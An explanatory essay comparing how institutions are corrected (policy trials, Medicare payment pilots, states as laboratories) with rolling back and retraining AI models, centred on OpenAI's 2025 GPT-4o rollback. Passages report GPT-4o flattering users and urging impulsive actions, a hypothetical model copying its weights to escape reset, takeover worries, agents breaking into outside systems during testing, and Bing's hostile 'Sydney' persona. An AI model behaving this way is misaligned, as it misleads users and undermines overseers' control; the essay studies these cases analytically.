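# Pilots, sandboxes, sunset clauses and receivership: how institutions are corrected, compared with retraining and rolling back an AI system

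## What it means to roll back an AI system

Rolling back an AI system means replacing the current version with an earlier saved one. Software companies have long done this with ordinary programs, and AI developers do it with models. When an update to a chatbot turns out badly, the developer can load the previous model to restore the old behaviour. Developers can also test a new version on a few users before releasing it to everyone, or train a faulty model further until its behaviour changes.

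Governments, firms and courts have tools that seem partly similar to rollback and retraining. A ministry can test a policy on randomly chosen households before adopting it. A legislature can write an expiry date into a law, a court can put an outsider in charge of a failing prison system, and a public authority can take over a failing bank. None of these tools can load an earlier version of the institution, because no complete copy exists, and many take months or years. They vary widely in how closely they resemble rollback or retraining and in how well they have worked.

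### Why compare institutions with AI systems

Writers on AI have made this comparison before. In a December 2017 talk, *Dude you broke the Future*, the science-fiction writer Charles Stross called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs. He argued that every company has an overt goal, such as making electric cars or beer, and an implicit goal of generating revenue, because a company without revenue goes bust or is bought by a larger one. Companies mostly earn revenue by pursuing the overt goal, but sometimes they try to manipulate their surroundings so that they receive money whether or not they meet it. Boing Boing (2017) noted that the writer Ted Chiang holds a similar view. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), makes a related argument about states, economies and cultures. In their account, these systems serve people fairly well today, partly because people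 steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A state that lives on oil revenue needs its citizens less and can ignore them more. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI labour could reduce this dependence much further, until some states optimize for their own persistence.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the dangers of advanced AI, set out the objections in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. A superintelligence would be a mind far beyond human ability, but a company consists of people, so it thinks no faster than they do. On a task that can't be split into parallel pieces, it does little better than its best employee. For example, a company the size of Microsoft playing Go in 2010 could have picked out its strongest player and still lost to the world champion. A firm far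 outperforms any single engineer at designing an airliner, because that work can be split up. Companies are also poor maximizers. An individual can often see a better strategy than the one a company is following, executives pass up profitable acts for fear of personal liability, and hardly any firm tries to improve its own reasoning. Rivals, governments, trading partners and the public also constrain every company, and they think as fast as it does.

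The psychiatrist Scott Alexander took a middle position in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He accepted that companies and future AIs may share a mechanism, the relentless pursuit of a goal narrower than human values, but denied that this likeness proves anything about how dangerous AI will be. Yudkowsky's objections weaken a comparison of correction methods less than they weaken the larger claim, because we can ask who notices when a school district fails, and what that person can do about it, without thinking the district is superintelligent. His points about people still matter because they identify a difference between the two cases. A developer corrects a model by replacing a file, but whoever corrects a company has to persuade, replace or threaten people with interests of their own.

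### Weights, saved states and tests

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes in text and calculates a probability for each possible next word or fragment of a word. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Training sets the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine this calculation. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights, although a conversation may leave traces in a chat log or a separate memory feature.

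A saved copy of a model's weights, which engineers call a checkpoint, can be a complete record of the model. Anyone who loads it into the same software with the same instructions has the same model. Its answers may still vary between runs because the program usually picks each word at random, but the probabilities it picks from are the same.

Retraining changes a model's weights. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure for ChatGPT. Engineers start with a base model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it on ideal responses written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model responds to prompts, a set of reward signals scores the responses, and the training program adjusts the weights to make highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover matters such as whether an answer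 is correct, safe and liked by users, and how much each signal counts shapes the resulting behaviour. Retraining therefore produces a new set of weights that nobody has used before, and the developer has to look for side effects. Rollback discards the current weights and restores an older set whose behaviour users already know.

An A/B test gives two versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. Because the groups are random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the version. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use. A staged release gives the new version to a growing share of users over hours or weeks, so that a fault that shows up early reaches fewer people. It is more a way to limit harm than to measure effects, and users need not be chosen at random.

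### Resetting a model between experiments

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that AIs will probably be much easier to control than people. One reason he gave is that after an experiment on an AI, a researcher can restore it to its exact original state, run a different experiment, and be sure that the first has not interfered with the second. People remember earlier experiments, so a psychologist comparing two ways of persuading someone needs two groups of people and has to hope that they are alike. A researcher with a saved model can try both ways on the same subject. Pope added that models cost little to experiment on, that a developer can apply a method that works on one copy to every other copy, and that no law protects a model from interventions that an employer could never try on an employee. In the discussion that followed, he said that a person can silently change religion,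 and no overseer can return that person's brain to its previous state.

A critic replied that the argument describes models too weak to interfere. A model skilled at hacking might find a flaw in the computers it runs on and copy its weights elsewhere, and resetting the original would leave the copy running. Pope conceded that this possibility counts against control but thought the advantages in favor of control outweighed it. Steven Byrnes raised a different difficulty in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, a reply to a related essay. He argued that even if control has an easy technical solution, competition and poor coordination between AI developers still give reason to worry about an AI takeover. On that view, a saved state helps only if somebody is willing to load it. Pope's point is strongest inside a laboratory, where the model has interacted only with a test environment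 that the researcher can also reset.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented rollback of a widely used model is OpenAI's reversal of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which the company had launched in ChatGPT in May 2024 and updated several times since. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week by that spring, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first notice about the rollback. The update combined several changes, meant partly to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but in OpenAI's early assessment, together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy (the tendency to flatter users and agree with them) in check.

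The checks before release did not catch this. Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test questions rather than real users, generally looked good. In the A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were mostly concerned with tone and style. None of the evaluations required for a release tracked sycophancy. OpenAI released the model on the strength of the evaluation and A/B results despite the testers' impressions, and later called that decision wrong.

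The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. OpenAI spent the next two days watching early usage, internal signals and user feedback, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. Engineers can make such a change quickly because it doesn't alter the model's weights, and this one softened much of the bad behaviour. On Monday 28 April OpenAI began the full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems.

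In its longer account of 2 May, the company promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before release.

Three months later OpenAI had to bring back a model it had removed. It launched GPT-5 on Thursday 7 August 2025 and withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, as Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, and The Hans India's *OpenAI Revives GPT-4o After GPT-5 Backlash, Restores Choice for Plus Users* mentions disappointment with the new model's tone. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days, as Ticong (2025) reported on 11 August in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*. Accounts of the exact day differ. The Hans India puts the reversal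 one day after the launch, while SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) ties it to a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on Tuesday 12 August. In a post quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*, Altman admitted that the company had "underestimated" how much people valued things about GPT-4o.

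OpenAI brought the older model back alongside GPT-5, so this was only a partial rollback. It too was possible because OpenAI still had the weights. It also complicates the lesson of April, when users' approval had helped a faulty update get released, because in the summer users' complaints brought back a model that Altman thought worse than its successor in most ways.

### What a rollback leaves in place

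Rolling back an AI system restores an earlier model but does not undo the effects of the newer one. OpenAI described the April version of GPT-4o as validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Restoring the old weights did not reverse anything users had done because of that encouragement. The problem is greater when the model works as an agent, which acts on computers instead of only answering questions. OpenAI and Anthropic, another leading developer, both disclosed in 2026 that agents had broken into the systems of outside organizations during testing.

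Rollback also depends on who holds copies of the weights. ChatGPT's weights stay on computers that OpenAI controls, so the company could switch every user back to an earlier version in a day. Other developers publish their weights for anyone to download. They can take the file down or offer a better one, but they cannot recall the copies on other people's machines. Anyone who has a copy can keep running it or retrain it for another purpose.

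A developer who restores old weights cannot clear the internet of text about the withdrawn model, and that text can affect later models. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and those texts went into the training data of later models. Models from unrelated companies now behave like Sydney after a few lines of prompting, though commercial developers usually adjust their products to prevent this. Kulveit and colleagues consider the actual harm small.

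### Five questions for any tool of correction

GPT-4o's history suggests what to ask of a policy trial, a sunset clause or a court-appointed receiver.

1. Is there a comparison group? OpenAI had one, and it still missed the fault. The company had trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then judged it partly by thumbs-up ratings, so a model that flattered people could do well on both. A comparison group gives information only about the outcomes that somebody chose to measure.

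2. Who can trigger the correction? In April OpenAI decided alone and needed nobody's consent. In August the users had no formal power, but they could complain and cancel their subscriptions. With institutions the power may lie with a judge, a regulator or a legislature, and sometimes with the same managers whose work has failed.

3. How long does it take? From the start of the release to the end of the rollback, the April episode lasted about five days. Roughly three of those went on noticing the fault and one on switching the models back. A fair comparison with an institution has to count the time before anyone acts as well as the time the remedy takes.

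4. What does the correction restore? OpenAI got back the exact weights it had used before. A new manager or a repealed law may bring back a service, a balance sheet or a legal position, with different people in the building and different habits among them.

5. Does the correction last? Old weights do not drift, but the pressure that produced the fault can outlive a rollback. OpenAI still wants users to like its models, and it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before April, so the version it restored was better without being free of the problem. The new tests, more than the old weights, are its protection against relapse, the return of the original failure after an intervention has ended. A prison system that slides back once the court's monitor has left has relapsed in the same sense.

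## Randomized trials of public policies

When a government introduces a reform everywhere at once, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. A randomized controlled trial (RCT) gets around this by giving the measure to randomly chosen people, schools or towns and comparing them with others that did not receive it. Of a public authority's tools, it most resembles the A/B test a developer runs on a new AI model.

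### Campbell's case for experimenting

In *Reforms as Experiments*, the psychologist Donald Campbell (1969) argued that governments should try out programmes to address particular social problems, find out whether they worked, and keep, copy, change or drop them accordingly. He said that most programmes ended without any evaluation that anyone could interpret, although many people thought governments already worked this way.

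Campbell's main example was a crackdown on speeding in Connecticut. After traffic deaths there reached a record 324 in 1955, Governor Abraham Ribicoff ordered unusually severe enforcement. The next year 284 people died, and Ribicoff credited the crackdown with saving 40 lives. Campbell pointed out that deaths varied a lot from year to year, and that the fall in 1956 was barely larger than the falls in 1952 and 1954, when there had been no crackdown. Governors also tend to act after an exceptionally bad year, and a more ordinary year usually follows whatever the government does, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. Because deaths kept falling after 1956, Campbell concluded that the crackdown had done some good, but he could not say how many of the 40 lives it had saved.

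Campbell blamed politics for the shortage of better evidence. Politicians present their reforms as certain to succeed, so an honest evaluation can embarrass them. He called such officials "trapped" and gave them mock advice, such as collecting testimonials from grateful participants. An "experimental" administrator commits to solving the problem rather than to one solution. This official announces that the government will try policy A for five years and switch to policy B if nothing improves, and can therefore survive policy A's failure. Campbell also wanted evaluators to judge policies and never individual administrators, because he expected officials who felt threatened to sabotage the measurements.

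### The steps of a trial

Suppose a city wants to know whether a postcard will persuade homeowners to make repairs required by the housing code. Its staff first choose the unit to randomize, which could be a house, a street or a whole neighbourhood. Smaller units give a more precise estimate because there are more of them. But neighbours talk, and if a postcard to one house leads a family next door that didn't get one to fix its roof, the comparison will understate the effect. Some policies, such as a new school timetable, can only be applied to larger units.

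A computer then assigns the units at random. If the city instead sent the card to owners who had asked for information, those owners would probably have made more repairs even without it. Lotteries can be politically awkward, so Campbell suggested ways to fit them into ordinary practice. Lobbying could decide which areas are eligible for a pilot, and a public draw could then pick one area from each matched pair. A government that can't start everywhere at once could randomize the order, so that the last areas to start serve as a comparison group for the first.

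Next the city mails the cards and leaves the other homes alone. The analysts have to count everyone they assigned a card, including people who threw it away. Campbell's mock advice to a trapped administrator also included comparing people who finished a training course with people who dropped out. Finishing is a sign of determination and a stable family, so even a worthless course will look good.

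The analysts measure the same outcome in the same way for both groups. Ideally they choose the outcome before the trial starts, such as the share of homes that pass inspection within six months. Campbell complained that pilot projects tended to keep records only on the places that received the programme. After seeing the results, whoever is in charge of the postcards decides whether to send them to everyone, rewrite them or stop sending them. Campbell wanted testing to continue after a reform was adopted, with a new evaluation in each place that adopted it.

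### How many units a trial needs

Chance alone will make two groups differ slightly, so a trial has to be large enough for a real effect to stand out. Let σ be the standard deviation of the outcome, which measures how much it varies from one person to another, and let δ be the smallest effect that the trial should be able to detect. A common rule gives the number of people needed in each group:

n ≈ 16σ²/δ²

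The 16 comes from two conventions. Researchers usually accept a 5 percent chance of finding an effect where there is none, and they want at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect of size δ. These correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors, which add up to 2.8. The standard error of the difference between two group averages is √(2σ²/n), so δ has to be at least 2.8 times that. Solving for n gives 2 × 2.8² × σ²/δ², or about 16σ²/δ².

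For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a person pays a fine on time, σ² equals p(1 − p), where p is the share of people who pay on time. Suppose 17.5 percent pay on time without a reminder, and a letter raises this by 1.4 percentage points. Then σ² is about 0.144, and the trial needs about 12,000 people in each group. If instead 26 percent pay on time without a reminder and the letter raises this by 8.7 points, about 400 people per group are enough. The effect is squared in the formula, so an effect half as large requires four times as many people.

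The required sample becomes impractically large when a government has to treat everyone in a city or state alike. People in one city share the same economy and the same officials, so a thousand of them give less information than a thousand people drawn from all over the country. If a trial measures m people in each city, and a share ρ of the total variation is between cities, the number of people needed rises by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If ρ is only 1 percent and the trial measures 1,000 people per city, the factor is about 11, and the 12,000 people needed per group become 132,000, spread over 132 cities. Measuring more people in each city hardly helps, because the number of cities per group can't fall below ρ times the original 12,000, which is 120.

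A trial with two groups of 120 cities would be very hard to organize, and the United States has only 50 states. With 25 states in each group, researchers could reliably detect only effects at least 0.8 times the standard deviation between states, and most policies have smaller effects. Pairing similar states and adjusting for earlier years' results can reduce the number of cities or states needed, but a country with one central bank cannot randomize its monetary policy. When states choose for themselves which policies to try, researchers have only non-randomized comparisons.

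### Nudges in journals and in government

The two worked examples come from trials of nudges. A nudge changes how a choice is presented to steer people, without forbidding anything or significantly changing their financial incentives. For example, a city might simplify a letter or tell residents that most of their neighbours have already paid. More than 200 government teams around the world now work on such changes.

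*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) covers 126 trials, involving 23 million people, run by two large American teams, the federal Office of Evaluation Sciences and the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which worked mainly with cities. On average, a nudge increased the share of people who did what the government wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in a sample of trials from academic journals.

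Selective publication accounts for about 70 percent of this gap in DellaVigna and Linos's final analysis. Researchers are less likely to write up a trial that finds no effect, and journals are less likely to publish it. The problem is worse when trials are small. The median journal trial had 484 people in each treatment group, against 10,006 in the government trials. With 484 people per group and a starting rate of 26 percent, an effect has to measure about 5.5 percentage points to be statistically significant. A nudge that adds 1.4 points can reach that threshold only if chance makes its measured effect about four times its true effect.

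The journal results show signs of selective publication. In a working paper, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) found more than four times as many journal studies just above the usual threshold of significance as just below it. The government trials had no such jump, because both teams recorded every trial regardless of its result. The working paper suggested that selective publication could explain the whole gap, so the published figure of 70 percent is more cautious. Most of the rest comes from differences between the nudges. For example, academics more often approached people in person, while governments mostly sent letters and emails.

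A government that relied on the journals would therefore expect about six times the gain it is likely to get. Experts also overestimated the gain, but by less. When DellaVigna and Linos asked researchers and practitioners to guess the average effect in the government trials, the median guess was 4 points, although people who worked on nudges professionally came much closer, at 1.95. Changing the wording of a letter costs almost nothing, so the smaller effect is no reason to stop. But most single trials by academics were too small to detect an effect of that size.

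### What cities did with the results

A trial can help correct a policy only if somebody acts on the result. DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 trials that 67 departments in 30 US cities had run with the Behavioural Insights Team between 2015 and 2019. In 2021 they asked each department whether it had since used any of the versions it tested, and found that this had happened for 27 percent of the trials.

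The strength of the evidence made little difference to whether cities adopted a nudge. They adopted 30 percent of the nudges that had a statistically significant benefit, 25 percent of those with a positive but uncertain result, and 25 percent of those that had no effect or made things worse. Experts had expected good results to matter much more. By the sample-size rule, so few trials could reliably detect only a difference of nearly 40 percentage points between the best and worst groups, so the evidence may still have had a moderate influence, but not an overwhelming one.

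Whether the city already sent the communication predicted adoption far better. Cities kept a tested version in 67 percent of cases when the trial had changed a letter or email they already sent, but in only 12 percent when it had created a new communication. DellaVigna and colleagues think the main reason is organizational inertia. Somebody already has the job of sending bills, so a revised bill goes out with the next batch, but a new reminder needs someone to take it on after the researchers leave. Cities that still employed the official who had worked on the trial adopted the nudge more often (33 percent against 19 percent), though that difference could be due to chance.

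As a result, the cities got about a third of the improvement that adopting every effective nudge would have brought. They also kept a quarter of the nudges that didn't work. The nudges were cheap changes to letters, and the cities had volunteered to test them, so adoption rates may well be lower for expensive or controversial policies.

### A reform that failed at scale in Kenya

Even a government that acts on good evidence may not get the result researchers found, because the policy it adopts can differ from the one they tested. Contract teachers in Kenya are a well-known case. These extra teachers are meant to reduce class sizes, and their short-term contracts are meant to give them more reason to work hard. Randomized trials in western Kenya and India had found that they raised pupils' test scores, as Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2012) note in *Scaling-up Proven Education Interventions*.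 The Kenyan government then set out to extend the scheme to all eight provinces.

Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) built a randomized trial into the national reform and described it in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*. Some schools received a contract teacher through an international charity, and others received one through the government on an identical contract. They report that the charity's teachers significantly raised test scores and the government's teachers had no effect. Differences in the teachers' recorded characteristics explained little of the gap.

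Randomizing which organization ran the scheme made it possible to separate the effect of management from that of local conditions. The charity's version worked in a wide range of places outside western Kenya, so the problem lay in how the government ran the scheme. J-PAL's *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning*, a summary from a research network that specializes in such trials, attributes the failure to political resistance and weak administration. In an earlier paper, *Scaling Up What Works*, Bold and colleagues suggest that the expansion itself triggered some of the political forces. A small trial may never meet that kind of opposition, because few people have reason to object to it.

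Campbell warned in 1969 that copies of a programme may leave out the component that made the original work. In Kenya, the missing component seems to have been an organization competent to run the programme. The trial shows that a randomized result applies to a policy together with the people who deliver it, though one trial cannot prove that governments always do worse than charities. AI developers face less of this problem, because the model they release to everyone has the same weights as the model they tested.

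### A permanent office for testing payments

Most policy trials are separate projects, but the United States has a permanent office for testing changes to its public health insurance, the Center for Medicare and Medicaid Innovation, which Congress created in 2010. It is part of the agency that runs Medicare, the insurance program for older and disabled people, and oversees Medicaid, the program for people on low incomes. The Center tests new ways of paying for care in pilots it calls "models" (unrelated to AI models). One pilot set a target price for a hip or knee replacement and the following 90 days of care. Hospitals earned extra if the total cost stayed below the target and repaid money if it went above.

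GAO's *CMS Innovation Center* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, describes how the Center runs a pilot. Staff develop a proposal, then usually spend 18 to 36 months building data systems and recruiting participants. The pilot runs for a fixed period, typically under ten years, and the Center reviews its results annually. By law the Center must change or end a pilot unless it finds that the pilot improves care without raising spending, or cuts spending without harming care. Nobody can challenge that decision in court. To expand a pilot nationwide, officials need CMS's chief actuary to certify that it won't increase spending, and in practice the actuary's office wants a 90 to 95 percent likelihood of savings. Congress gives the Center $10 billion a decade, so it doesn't have to ask for money every year.

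In principle, this is a much stronger tool of correction than a city's trial of a letter, because the law makes each pilot's future depend on its results. But many of the pilots are not randomized trials. Participation is usually voluntary, and evaluators have to compare participants with similar hospitals or doctors outside the pilot. As more pilots run at once, it gets harder to find hospitals or doctors that aren't in one.

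### What the Innovation Center has achieved

The Congressional Budget Office (2023), which estimates the cost of federal programmes, found that the Center spent $7.9 billion on its pilots between 2011 and 2020, and that the pilots reduced spending on care by $2.6 billion. The net cost was $5.4 billion (the figures are rounded), or about 0.1 percent of net Medicare spending. The Office's original 2010 method would have predicted a saving of $2.8 billion over the same years. Of 49 pilots with published evaluations, six produced statistically significant savings. Officials certified four for expansion, and GAO found that the number was still four in January 2025, by which time the Center had tested 70 pilots.

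| Pilot | What it tested | Saving during the test | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pioneer Accountable Care Organization | Groups of doctors and hospitals share responsibility for the cost of their patients' care | $384 million in two years | Medicare took up some elements in a permanent programme |
| Diabetes prevention | Coaching on diet and exercise for people at high risk | $2,650 per person in 15 months | Nationwide from 2018, with no evidence of savings since |
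| Ambulance approval | Approval in advance for repeated non-emergency rides | $1 billion in five years | In every state by August 2022 |
| Home health payments | Higher payments for agencies that give better care | $949 million in five years | Nationwide from 2022 |

The diabetes programme has also failed at scale so far. It saved money in the test, and the actuary certified it, but a later evaluation found no significant change in Medicare spending. By 2021, only 4,848 people had taken part in the expanded version.

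Voluntary participation is a major reason for the poor overall savings. Hospitals and doctors join when they expect to gain, and they can leave when they start to lose money. GAO found that between zero and 78 percent of participants dropped out, depending on the pilot. The Center also has to offer generous terms to attract participants, which uses up the savings it hopes to measure. The Congressional Budget Office adds that overlapping pilots gave the same providers conflicting incentives.

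Savings are also hard to measure. Some assessments compare a group's spending with a target that officials set in advance, and a group can beat a generous target without spending less than it otherwise would have. The Congressional Budget Office gives more weight to studies that use a comparison group. Its own total is uncertain too, partly because it leaves out savings from a permanent Medicare programme that drew on the Center's experience.

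Jodey Arrington, the Republican chairman of the House Budget Committee, called the share of pilots expanded "a failure", as the National Law Review's *Election Year Politics and Policy at CMMI* reported in April 2026. The low share is weak evidence for this by itself, since a pilot that keeps a bad idea from spreading is useful. The cost is better evidence, because in the first decade the pilots that never won certification added $8.0 billion to federal spending, while the four that did saved a net $2.6 billion. But the savings from successful pilots can continue for decades, and the Congressional Budget Office expects the Center to start saving money in some years before 2030. It still projects a net cost of $1.3 billion for the second decade, and suggests the Center could do better by ending unpromising pilots sooner.

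### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The Center ended several pilots early in 2025, before launching new ones at a faster pace, according to *CMS Innovation Center's direction in 2026* from Becker's. Poor results were only one of the reasons. The AAMC, which represents American medical schools, notes that one pilot closed that December because several evaluations had not shown the projected savings. Maryland's limit on Medicare spending per person also ended early, but because the state was moving to a successor pilot. Making Care Primary, a pilot for primary-care clinics, began in 2024 and ended by the end of 2025, although the agency has said that preventive care may need long tests before savings appear.

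Agencies can also expand a pilot before its results are in. ACCESS, a ten-year pilot that began in July 2026, pays organizations to manage chronic illnesses with the help of technology and ties the payments to patients' health. On 15 September the agency announced that it would add heart failure, lung disease, addiction and other conditions in spring 2027. Mondaq's *CMS Expands The ACCESS Model* reports that 160 organizations are taking part and that three in four people with Medicare qualify for at least one part of the scheme. At the time of the announcement, the pilot had run for less than three months, and no patient could have completed the initial twelve months of treatment for chronic muscle and joint pain. The change enlarges the test and is not a certified national expansion, but the agency cannot have based it on a full year of results.

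Another pilot, BALANCE, was meant to widen coverage of weight-loss drugs, and its Medicare part was due to begin in January 2027. In April 2026 the agency postponed that part indefinitely, as TechTarget's *CMS benches BALANCE Model for Medicare* reported. The agency gave no reason, but it had said it would not go ahead if too few insurers joined, and major insurers had not committed to joining.

The Center is now making more pilots compulsory, which should reduce both problems. Only two of the 24 pilots running in January 2025 required providers to take part. The Center has since started compulsory pilots for organ transplants and episodes of hospital care, and it plans another for specialist doctors in 2027. Providers who expect to lose money can't opt out of these, so the results should be a better guide to what would happen nationwide.

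### What happens after the result

A policy trial creates a fair comparison in the same way as an A/B test, but it can't be reset afterwards. After an A/B test, the developer can put every user back on the old model. A policy trial has no equivalent, because the policy is usually meant to change people's lives. A pupil who spent a year with a contract teacher cannot have that year again with a different one, and a clinic that hired staff for a payment pilot still employs them when the pilot ends. Researchers can give the same people a second policy, but they have already lived through the first.

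Someone also has to act on a trial's result. The same is true of an A/B test, but OpenAI could act on its own findings about GPT-4o, whereas the researchers who tested city letters had no power to send them. Even at the Innovation Center, where the law requires a response to poor results, officials judge when the evidence is good enough to act on. Campbell's idea of naming policy B in advance would make a failed trial harder to ignore, but officials would have to keep the promise, and after five years they may no longer be in office.

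## States and regions as policy laboratories

The fifty American states are too few for most randomized trials, but they pass different laws on their own, and each can observe the results in the others. The image of states as laboratories comes from US Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis, who used it in a 1932 case about the ice business.

### Brandeis and the ice case

In 1925 Oklahoma declared ice-making a public business and required a licence from anyone who wanted to enter it. A state commission could refuse the licence if existing firms met local needs. The New State Ice Company, which had a licence, sued a competitor named Liebmann, who didn't have one. A majority of the U.S. Supreme Court sided with Liebmann in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932). It held that ice-making was an ordinary private business, that the rule infringed the liberty guaranteed by the Fourteenth Amendment,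 and that a state could not save such a law by calling it an experiment.

Brandeis dissented, though he didn't claim the law was wise. Some businessmen thought limits on new entrants would cure the Depression's overproduction. Brandeis wrote that nobody knew whether they were right, and he considered the obstacles to success grave. But science and invention had advanced by trial and error, and he wanted courts to let governments proceed the same way. A state could "try novel social and economic experiments without risk to the rest of the country." The Court never overruled the decision, but later rulings that gave legislatures broad power over business have in effect replaced it, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann (1932)*.

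The idea of states as policy laboratories combines two independent claims: a failed experiment harms only the state that tries it, and the other states learn from the result.

The harm from a state's policy experiment often doesn't stay inside its border, because people, goods and firms move between states. Gerken and Dawson's *Living Under Someone Else's Law* gives the example of a Vermont law that required a label on any genetically modified food sold in the state, even if the producer had no facilities there. A state that taxes or regulates firms more lightly than its neighbours may also draw business away from them. Even when the harm does stay inside the border, a state law may cover millions of people for years, whereas a software developer can limit an A/B test to a small share of users for a few days.

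### Why states may experiment too little

Other states can learn from a new policy only if one state tries it first. Rose-Ackerman (1980) argued in *Risk Taking and Reelection* that politicians seeking re-election have too little reason to go first, because they can free-ride by waiting and copying whatever succeeds elsewhere.

Suppose a trial of a new policy costs 10 and has a 20 percent chance of success, and a successful policy is worth 20 to each of 50 states. A single state would expect a benefit of only 0.2 × 20 = 4 from paying for the trial, so it declines. But the 50 states together would expect a benefit of 200, because the other 49 can copy a success for free.

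A single trial would be too few. If 13 states each tested a different version, and the outcomes were independent, the probability that all 13 would fail is 0.8¹³, or about 5.5 percent. In that case, a fourteenth trial would have a 20 percent chance of producing a gain of 1,000 across the country, so its expected value is about 11 (0.055 × 0.2 × 1,000), slightly more than it costs. The states would therefore do best to run 14 trials, but they run none if each considers only its own interest.

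Making trials cheaper helps less than one might expect. At a cost of 3, one state would run a trial even if no other did. A second would too, since it expects a gain of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, but a third expects only 2.56 and waits, although 19 trials would be worth running at that cost. Each state would also rather that another went first.

States do pass new laws all the time, so something must offset free-riding. One possibility is federal money, although in the original example the federal government would have to pay about 98 percent of the cost before a fourteenth state gained by taking part. Another is the variety of policies available to test, because a state learns more by testing something its neighbours haven't tried than by repeating their trial. Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, found that free-riding gets worse as the number of governments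 grows, but that having several policies to choose from can favour decentralized experiments. Strumpf's model makes the strong assumption that a central government can test only one policy at a time, whereas real central governments often apply different policies in different regions.

### The threat of a later federal rule

*Experimentation in Federal Systems* (Callander and Harstad, 2013) examines how the prospect of a federal rule changes the incentive to experiment. In the basic model, two states want somewhat different policies. Each designs a policy and decides whether to pay for a trial. A trial succeeds with probability p, and a state whose trial fails can switch to its neighbour's successful policy, though that policy suits it less well.

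Let V be the value of a successful policy, and let D be the extra cost to a state of living with its neighbour's design instead of its own. Assume that the neighbour is running a trial and that both designs are equally far from the national centre. If each state keeps control of its own policy, running a trial is worth

p(1 − p)V + p²D.

The first term covers the case where the state succeeds and its neighbour fails. The second covers the case where both succeed, and the state's own trial gains it only a policy that suits it better.

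Now suppose that a federal government will later impose one of the two policies on both states. It picks a success over a failure, and chooses evenly between two successes or two failures. The trial is then worth

p(1 − p)V + pD/2.

The second expression is larger whenever p is below one half. With V = 20, p = 0.2 and D = 10, the threat of a federal rule raises the value of a trial from 3.6 to 4.2, so a state facing a cost of 3.8 would run the trial only under the threat. Callander and Harstad compare the arrangement to a tournament in which the loser has to adopt the winner's policy. Without the federal rule, states may choose designs that their neighbours will not want to copy, so that the neighbours have to run their own trials. Both states would be better off if they could agree not to do this.

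The federal rule forces a single policy on states that want different ones, and it loses its advantage as the number of states grows. In a version of the model with n states, Callander and Harstad found that leaving them free is always better when n is at least 1/p, where p is the chance of success. At a 20 percent chance, that means five or more states, so the model does not support threatening fifty states with a uniform rule to encourage experiments.

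### Do states copy what works?

A policy can spread between states without evidence that it does any good. *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (Center for the Study of Federalism, 2024) describes states that set up lotteries to compete with neighbouring states, where their residents were going to buy tickets. Legislators may also copy a law because it was popular with voters elsewhere.

The best-known evidence that states learn from results comes from the Children's Health Insurance Program, which lets states design their own coverage for children in poor families. *States as Policy Laboratories* (Volden, 2006) compared every pair of states in each year from 1998 to 2001 to see whether one had moved its programme closer to the other's. States were more likely to copy successful programmes than failing ones. Success mattered most for changes that cut costs, and it mattered more to legislatures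 than to administrative agencies. States also tended to copy others with similar politics, populations and budgets, so a good result in a very different state may have had less influence. The study covers four years of one programme, and states that face the same problem can adopt similar policies without copying each other.

More recent evidence is less encouraging. *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2025) traced 602 laws across 48 states from the 1950s to 2020. For each law and year, it looked at the states that had not yet adopted the law and measured whether similar states had adopted it more often than chance would predict. It did this separately for states that were near each other, had similar populations and economies, voted similarly for president, or were governed by the same party.

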